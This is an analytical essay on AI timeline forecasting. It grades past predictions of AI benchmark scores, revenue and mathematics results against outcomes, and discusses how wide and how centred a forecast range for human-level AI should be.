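The predicted dates can depend heavily on the form of the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its author found that changing one of those 33, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster can put a range on that parameter, but the resulting range of dates will not account for obstacles the model has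 no parameter for, such as a shortage of good training data.

Forecasters can allow for such doubts by mixing in other models or by adjusting the output themselves. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In August, Halstead lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because he thought they were too confident, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after 2034. He did not calculate the size of these reductions, and forecasters can find out whether such adjustments are large enough only by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

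## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The clearest exceptions are the people who follow AI most closely and some company leaders. The first group's forecasts were close on several tests in 2025, while those company leaders overestimated the pace of progress. Nearly all the forecasts that can be scored looked only one to three years ahead, so they show how well people judge the pace of progress but not whether people can predict when AI will reach human level.

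### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included questions about the near future as well as distant threats. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI's results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

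| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the logarithmic score would increase the weight given to experts relative to superforecasters by a factor of about 65. They probably weren't independent, since better language models raised all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is closer to 3.

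The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

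Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Forecasters had also underestimated some results in earlier contests. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores (results on standard AI tests) from 2021 to 2023, and some scores fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

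### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panel has repeated the error over much shorter periods. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

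The five-year forecast had proved wrong within a few weeks, though a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, a score that a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have got. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so luck on one run can't explain the whole error.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted.

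The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. That matched METR's long-run trend as of August 2025, but the more recent doubling time was four months or less. Extending the recent trend from 1.5 hours would have given about six hours by December, which Todd had forecast as a member of the panel.

Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
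|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

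Three of Todd's five intervals were right. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, missed because progress was faster than he expected. Two of the three successes are provisional because they concern task length and revenue at the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, though he still expected the result to fall inside his interval.

Five intervals are too few to show whether he sets them too narrow. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits 26% of the time. LEAP questions often use the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, which bound a 50% interval, and three hits in five would then be about right.

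Todd's explanation of why his forecasts missed is more useful than the number that missed. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. He also misread gains in scores that were still near zero. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect 10% to be followed by 12%, and will be badly wrong a year later.

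### Mathematics in 2026

The largest misses were in mathematics. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey had given a median date of about 2054 for a problem of that kind. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both problems, along with the Erdős unit distance conjecture, among the long-standing problems resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

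Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have given some chance to a solution by 2026. If they had expected the same chance every year, their median would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The logarithmic score for that forecast would be a penalty of 4.6 bits, larger than for any forecast of the tournament's AI outcomes except the superforecasters' 2.3%.

Later forecasters, who had seen more progress, did only somewhat better. In August and September 2025, 277 experts told LEAP that AI had a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Todd estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

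Part of the pessimism came from the rules for counting a solution. The prize cannot be awarded until at least two years after publication, and many of the experts with low forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) said this made a qualifying solution by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) instead requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish its proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and about a 26% chance of a date before 2030. Their middle 50% ran from before 2030 to 2045.

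### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

About 421 people took a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to forecast AI's results at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

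| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
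| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on research tasks and mathematics, but they predicted slightly too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and far too little on cybersecurity and revenue. Their accuracy on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% by the time the organizers updated the survey.

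The revenue forecast is the most informative miss, because it came from people who expected fast progress. It was too low even after correcting the survey's outdated starting value to $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19 billion from the corrected value, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in most respects. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities it forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario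 described what its writers saw as the most likely path, and their median forecast was later than the scenario's timeline, so somewhat slower progress is not evidence against their ranges.

Company leaders also expected progress too soon, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. He found that reading "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have worked well. By September, however, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about an olympiad gold medal. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. The site logs the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss.

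Older records are also mixed. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their timing "just right" on a first look at the results. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a later Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters have thus underestimated how well AI does on tests and, more recently, how much people will pay for it, but the record is too mixed to conclude that they underestimate AI in general.

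### Intervals that could not all be right

Sometimes we can tell that intervals are too narrow before anyone knows the answer. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. For one question, they estimated what percentage of contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, so an interval of 0 to 100 was certain to contain the answer. Two intervals that don't overlap can't both be right, and Carlini (2025) found that at most half of his readers could be right, whatever the result.

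A single question like this doesn't prove overprecision, because even calibrated people can disagree badly now and then. But for the overall hit rate to reach 90%, such questions can make up no more than one in five, assuming that at most half of the intervals are right on them and every interval is right on the others. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across all of his questions.

Some of his readers put the upper end of their interval below 50% of contestants, although he thought existing models could already beat half the field in some contests. Others gave very high numbers. Shifting all the forecasts towards faster progress would have improved the low ones, but it would have left everyone's intervals just as narrow.

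### When AI would match superforecasters

Forecasting is one narrow task for which there is a published date range for parity between AI and humans, and that range can be checked. FRI runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best AI had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. By extending this trend in a straight line, they projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that this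 would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

The date of parity depended on which questions the line was fitted to. The line for data questions reached parity in June 2026 and the line for market questions in March 2026, both earlier than the line for all questions. The market result was also suspect, because several models had copied the market prices given in their instructions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

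In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The announcement came four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. LEAP's panel had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on the benchmark, rather than match them. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts could still prove right, since AI has only matched superforecasters so far.

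Google DeepMind's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but it may still be worse than them. It did worse in the comparison, with a p-value of 0.14. This means that a system exactly as good as superforecasters would do at least this much worse by chance 14% of the time, which is too often to prove a gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also warns that its superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

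Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, raised several objections in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*:

- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often.
- Many of the "market" questions, such as which of two footballers will score more goals, are really data questions.
- Nobody has shown that the leading systems do more than combine market prices.

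The objection about prices has some support. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested ForecastBench's entrants against the market prices they had been shown. After allowing for the number of tests, no entrant beat the price, including the superforecaster median. When an AI matches superforecasters on these questions, it may therefore show mainly that both stay close to the market. One reader objected from the other side, complaining to the Forecasting Research Institute that it compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

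Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by running a live contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. A score of zero means the teams are level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to be significant, though professionals still took the top four individual places.

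In two quite different tests, AI now performs about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on short-term questions. FRI's interval therefore seems to have included the right date, but this is a weak success because the interval was more than two years wide and relied on a straight-line trend continuing, though its central date was off by only a few months. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus had extended its own data in the same way and got June 2027 for AI systems without special forecasting software. Both extrapolations were much closer than Silver's judgment, which fits the tournament's finding that a simple trend is hard to beat.

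Neither test shows that AI will become better than people at forecasting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that the evidence will be decisive by about 2028.

### Three explanations for misses in one direction

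When most outcomes arrive sooner than people expected, their intervals may have been too narrow, their central estimates may have been too late, or a single surprise may have affected every question. Each of these problems would need a different correction.

The table shows what 80% intervals would look like in each case if errors follow a bell curve. In the shared-surprise case, half of the variance comes from a cause common to all the questions, and that cause turns out 1.5 standard deviations on the fast side. It should land at least that far on the fast side in about one period in 15.

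| Explanation | Progress faster than the interval | Progress slower than the interval | What later periods would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals half as wide as they should be | 26% | 26% | Misses on both sides |
| Right width, but centred one standard deviation too late | 39% | 1% | Misses on the same side |
| Calibrated, but hit by a shared surprise | 38% | 0% | 10% on each side, on average |

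If intervals are too narrow but centred correctly, misses should fall on both sides unless the errors are correlated. Misses in one direction could mean that the forecasts were centred too late or that one surprise affected many questions at once. These explanations look almost identical within one period, however many questions it includes, so distinguishing them requires results from separate periods.

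The wrong correction can be as bad as no correction. The next table shows the average interval score in units of the standard deviation, where lower is better.

| Correction | If the centre really was one standard deviation too late | If it was a one-off surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Make the interval 1.5 times as wide | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Move the centre by one standard deviation | 3.5 | 5.3 |
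| Move the centre by half a standard deviation | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right does best here by moving the centre of the forecast part of the way. Widening the error bars does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, but it offsets only a small part of the harm from a centre that is too late.

The record supports all three explanations to some extent. Carlini's readers gave intervals that were too narrow, whether AI progressed faster or slower than they expected. Superforecasters' central estimates put progress too late in Steinhardt's contests, in the tournament and again in LEAP. If those count as three separate periods, an unbiased forecaster would miss on the slow side in all three one time in eight, so the pattern only suggests a bias. In the spring 2026 forecast of METR task length, the panel's median matched an outdated trend, which is a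 specific mistake that forecasters can correct. Both Todd and the machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's contests seem to have corrected that kind of error.

The mathematics results look more like a single surprise that all the forecasters shared. Researchers, LEAP experts and Todd all gave these results low probabilities, and the same jump in AI ability made all of them wrong. Counting each solved problem as a separate failed forecast would exaggerate the evidence against these forecasters.

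One reason to discount the record as a whole is that people write forecasting questions about benchmarks that attract attention, and AI companies work hardest on those same benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks may therefore rise faster than AI ability in general.

### What the misses mean for human-level AI

How far a short-term miss moves a long-term forecast depends on why the miss happened. Suppose someone expected human-level AI in 20 years, and AI then made three years' worth of expected progress in 18 months. If the burst was a one-off, 17 years of progress remain at the old pace, and the forecast date moves 18 months earlier. If progress continues at double speed, the remaining 17 years' worth takes eight and a half years, and the date moves ten years earlier. The evidence supports either revision, so a forecaster has to give some weight to both.

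LEAP's panelists have revised their views only modestly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or so has also been little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. One reason is that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about the date, because one of them thinks test scores are a poor guide to performance on real work. In the XPT, short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's views on existential risk, though with only 38 questions the analysis could easily have missed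 a modest relationship. A more direct test will come in 2030, when a tournament question resolves on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

How far someone should move their date for human-level AI depends on why they chose it. Many of the LEAP experts who gave low odds on a Millennium problem argued that current AI could not produce deep new ideas, or that it would need an entirely new design. Anyone who expected human-level AI late in the century for either reason has lost much of the case for that date. Someone who expects a late date because robots still can't do most physical work has learned much less from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

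## How wide a forecast for human-level AI should be

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued for a very wide range because well-informed people disagree so much, and gave an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His reasons for a late upper end still hold, but evidence published since then is a good reason to give early dates more probability than he did.

### Ord's argument

The argument has three premises:

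1. Well-informed people disagree widely. Early in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.
2. Few people have good reason to think they see more clearly than everyone who disagrees with them. If two people are equally well informed, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth half the time.
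3. Many of these people have broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot.

Ord concludes that everyone's distribution should be broad, and suggests averaging those three curves as a reasonable start. The first two premises are reasons to spread probability across the experts' central dates. The third is a reason to also include the width of each expert's own forecast.

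His distribution covers "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with ours. His median is 2038, and he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. The last column below is calculated from these figures, assuming a constant yearly chance within each period.

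| Period | Chance of arrival | Yearly chance if it hasn't arrived yet |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 10% | 6% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 2038 to 2126 | 40% | 1.8% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The 80% interval ends in 2126 mostly because the yearly chance drops after 2038. If the chance stayed at 6.5%, the interval would end in about 2062.

Ord gave the same median and interval in an interview recorded in July. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises his reasons for taking late dates seriously. If greater computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the field may need new ideas, which could take a long time to find. Nobody knows how many more abilities AI must master beyond those that current benchmarks test. Recent gains have also been concentrated in tasks where a computer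 can check the answer. An AI can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, but learning to run a café that way would mean first running 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even so, Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Whether the disagreement justifies the width

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Amodei, Erdil and Ord were forecasting three different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people in the same organisation looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions. For example, the upper ends of the ranges given by the AI Futures Project's three forecasters in August were 40 years apart.

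A forecaster who follows Ord's argument can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose one expert's own evidence points to 2030 and another's to 2050, and each has already widened their range in case the other is right. Averaging their probability curves then adds the disagreement a second time. To avoid this, the forecaster can ask experts what they would believe without deferring to anyone, and average those answers.

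The second premise is weaker if some experts have better records than others. In the 2022 tournament, the AI results favoured domain experts over superforecasters by a factor of about 3 if we count them as a single surprise. Suppose one group gives a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 5% chance that it arrives after 2060, while another group gives 10% and 40%. The table shows how much the combined forecast changes if we trust the first group more.

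| Weight on early group to late group | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance after 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 35% | 23% |
| 3 to 1 | 48% | 14% |
| 6 to 1 | 53% | 10% |

Bringing the upper end of the 80% interval down to 2060 requires a weighting of 6 to 1. Short-term forecasting records hardly justify that, since they have so far helped little in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

### How much new evidence should narrow the range

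The strongest new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the source of the doubled pace at Anthropic that prompted the AI Futures Project's November revision. Other forecasters moved to much earlier dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development.

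Suppose the acceleration is three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by March 2031 as it is otherwise. Ord's probability that it arrives by then would rise from about 18%, allowing for the months already passed, to about 40%, and his median would move to 2034. But the upper end of his 80% interval would only fall from 2126 to about 2111, because the evidence reduces the probability of every date after March 2031 by the same factor. To bring the upper end down to 2050, the acceleration would have to be about 19 times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by March 2031 as it is otherwise.

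The report's evidence probably isn't that strong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests one such interpretation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from training models to reason, but later. If so, the acceleration is much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

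Another possible cause is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that METR did not rule this out. One model predicts that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The reported speedup reached a factor of 12 in October. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, their answers implied a factor of only about 1.3. But they compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

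His most important objection is that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is only one step towards human-level AI. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields that takes years to collect. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence.

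Estimating the two steps separately shows how much the forecast depends on the second. Suppose someone gave a 40% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 and, if that happened, a 50% chance that human-level AI would follow within two years. The chance of both is 20%. If METR's report led them to raise the first figure to 70%, the chance of both would rise to 35%, and if they also raised the second to 60%, it would reach 42%. Even if they became certain of the first step, they would still see a 40–50% chance that human-level AI would take more than two years to follow or never arrive.

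A range that ends around 2030 is hard to defend because the forecaster has to be nearly certain that AI will automate research soon, that this will quickly lead to human-level AI in every other field, and that neither government action nor shortages will delay this. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is only 73%.

A range that excludes the next few years is no easier to defend. A shortage of data from other fields is a reason to expect a delay, but nobody knows that it will cause one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that giving superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful probability is clearly a mistake, though he also worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to early dates.

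### What a wrong range costs

The logarithmic score can show how sure someone must be of an early date before a concentrated forecast is the better choice. Forecast A gives 20% to each year from 2027 to 2030, or 80% in total, and 0.5% to each of the next 40 years. Forecast B gives 8% to each of the same four years, or 32% in total, and 1.7% to each of the next 40.

If the arrival is early, A beats B by log₂(20/8), or 1.32 bits. If it comes later, B wins by log₂(1.7/0.5), or 1.77 bits. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the two forecasts are equally good when

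1.32p = 1.77(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 57%. The table shows the penalties in bits, where lower is better, and includes an equal mixture of the two forecasts.

| | Arrival in 2027–2030 | Arrival in 2031–2070 | Average if the early chance is 32% | Average if it is 57% | Average if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2.3 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Forecast B | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
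| Equal mixture | 2.8 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Someone who gives an early arrival a 55% chance should still prefer B to A. The mixture is a good choice for anyone who is unsure, because it is never more than about 0.6 bits worse than the better forecast, while the wrong forecast is 1.3 or 1.8 bits worse.

Ord's 20% chance by early 2031 is well below the break-even point of 57%, so he should choose B. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts before 2028, so their chance by the end of 2030 is probably above 57%, which favours A. In early December, Metaculus had a central estimate of April 2030, which would put its forecasters close to 57%. These forecasts use different definitions, but much of the practical disagreement is about whether the chance of an early arrival is nearer 20% or 70%.

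Even forecast A's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2050, and B's runs from 2028 to 2065. An interval can therefore look broad while most of the probability falls within a few years, which is a good reason to report the median as well. Both forecasts also give no probability to dates after 2070 or to human-level AI never arriving, so either outcome would bring an infinite penalty. Ord's figures imply about a 27% chance that one of these outcomes occurs.

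### Setting and reporting a range

A forecaster can put a range together in six steps.

A forecast of human-level AI should state what the AI must be able to do and whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. Planners usually need the overall chance, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown needs adjusting. If the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, the overall chance is 45%.

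**2. Starting from several methods.** A forecaster should start with forecasts that rest on different evidence, such as a trend model, an expert survey and a broad judgment like Ord's. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues made extrapolations that relied heavily on data from one company, so these should not count as independent methods.

**3. Mixing the forecasts.** The forecaster chooses a weight for each model and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each year. The table shows invented forecasts for a single definition, with 40% of the weight on the trend model and 30% on each of the others.

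| Chance by the end of | Trend model | Expert survey | Broad judgment | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| 2030 | 70% | 10% | 16% | 36% |
| 2035 | 85% | 20% | 36% | 51% |
| 2050 | 92% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| 2100 | 96% | 80% | 88% | 89% |

**4. A forecaster can check both tails.** For the early tail, they can describe how the AI could arrive within a year and ask whether a bet on it would be fair at 11%. For the late tail, they can work out the curve's chance of arrival in each year, given no arrival before then. This chance is about 10% from 2028 to 2030, 5% in the early 2030s and 2% after 2050. It falls because each year without an arrival is evidence against the trend model, whose weight would drop from 40% to 12% by the end of 2035. Anyone who expects the yearly chance to stay higher would need to move the late dates earlier.

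**5. Reporting two or three percentiles.** The mixture gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by late 2027, a 50% chance by about 2035, and a 10% chance of arriving after about 2100 or never. This summary fits in one sentence and is hard to mistake for a prediction that the AI will arrive in 2035.

**6. Set dates for revision.** At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates. Important evidence such as METR's report can arrive at any time, so forecasters also need to name events that would prompt a revision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reconsidering late dates for AGI once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

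The first trigger may be close. If AI can now finish a week's work and that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach four weeks in about seven months. It is worth deciding in advance how far that result would move the forecast, and what would push the forecast to a later date, such as a longer doubling time or a finding that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from computing power.

### Why a single year misleads planners

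The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when people remember only one year from a forecast. Many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction, although a co-author had suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* treating it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

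Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean three to five years. When the named year passes without the event, people may dismiss the forecasters and the risks they warned about, even if the outcome was well within the range they forecast. The same team's November forecast again points to 2027, so the public may soon judge it by whether the event happens that year.

Planning around a single year also distorts decisions about long projects. Suppose a planner treats Ord's median of 2038 as the date, and wants projects begun in March 2026 to finish before transformative AI arrives. A ten-year project then looks certain to finish in time, and a fifteen-year one looks worthless. On Ord's full distribution, the ten-year project has about a 57% chance of finishing in time and the fifteen-year project about 47%, so the longer one is the better choice if it would do a third more good.

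Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book. He thought it would take about five years to have a real impact, so he gave it a four in five chance of being in time. Later projects also have to suit a changed world, with different governments and perhaps different leading AI companies.

### What a wide range does and doesn't excuse

A wide range of plausible dates is a good reason not to name a single year, and to support projects that would become useful at different times. It doesn't justify picking the most convenient date in the range. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten or more, the town needs an evacuation plan now. It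 should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take longer than a year.

Uncertainty also doesn't justify waiting for better forecasts. Ord expects most of it to remain until transformative AI is about to arrive, when only hasty responses would be possible. Early arrival may deserve more preparation than its probability alone would suggest, because society is least prepared for it. Jurkovic, for example, urges people to work on measures that could succeed within 6 to 12 months, even though his median forecast for superintelligence is later than that.

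Ord recommends dividing the work of preparing for different arrival dates, so that people who can achieve something soon do so while others spend a decade building institutions. Mowshowitz says the overall plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't. He had not seen a plan that would make a good outcome likely if superintelligence arrived that soon.
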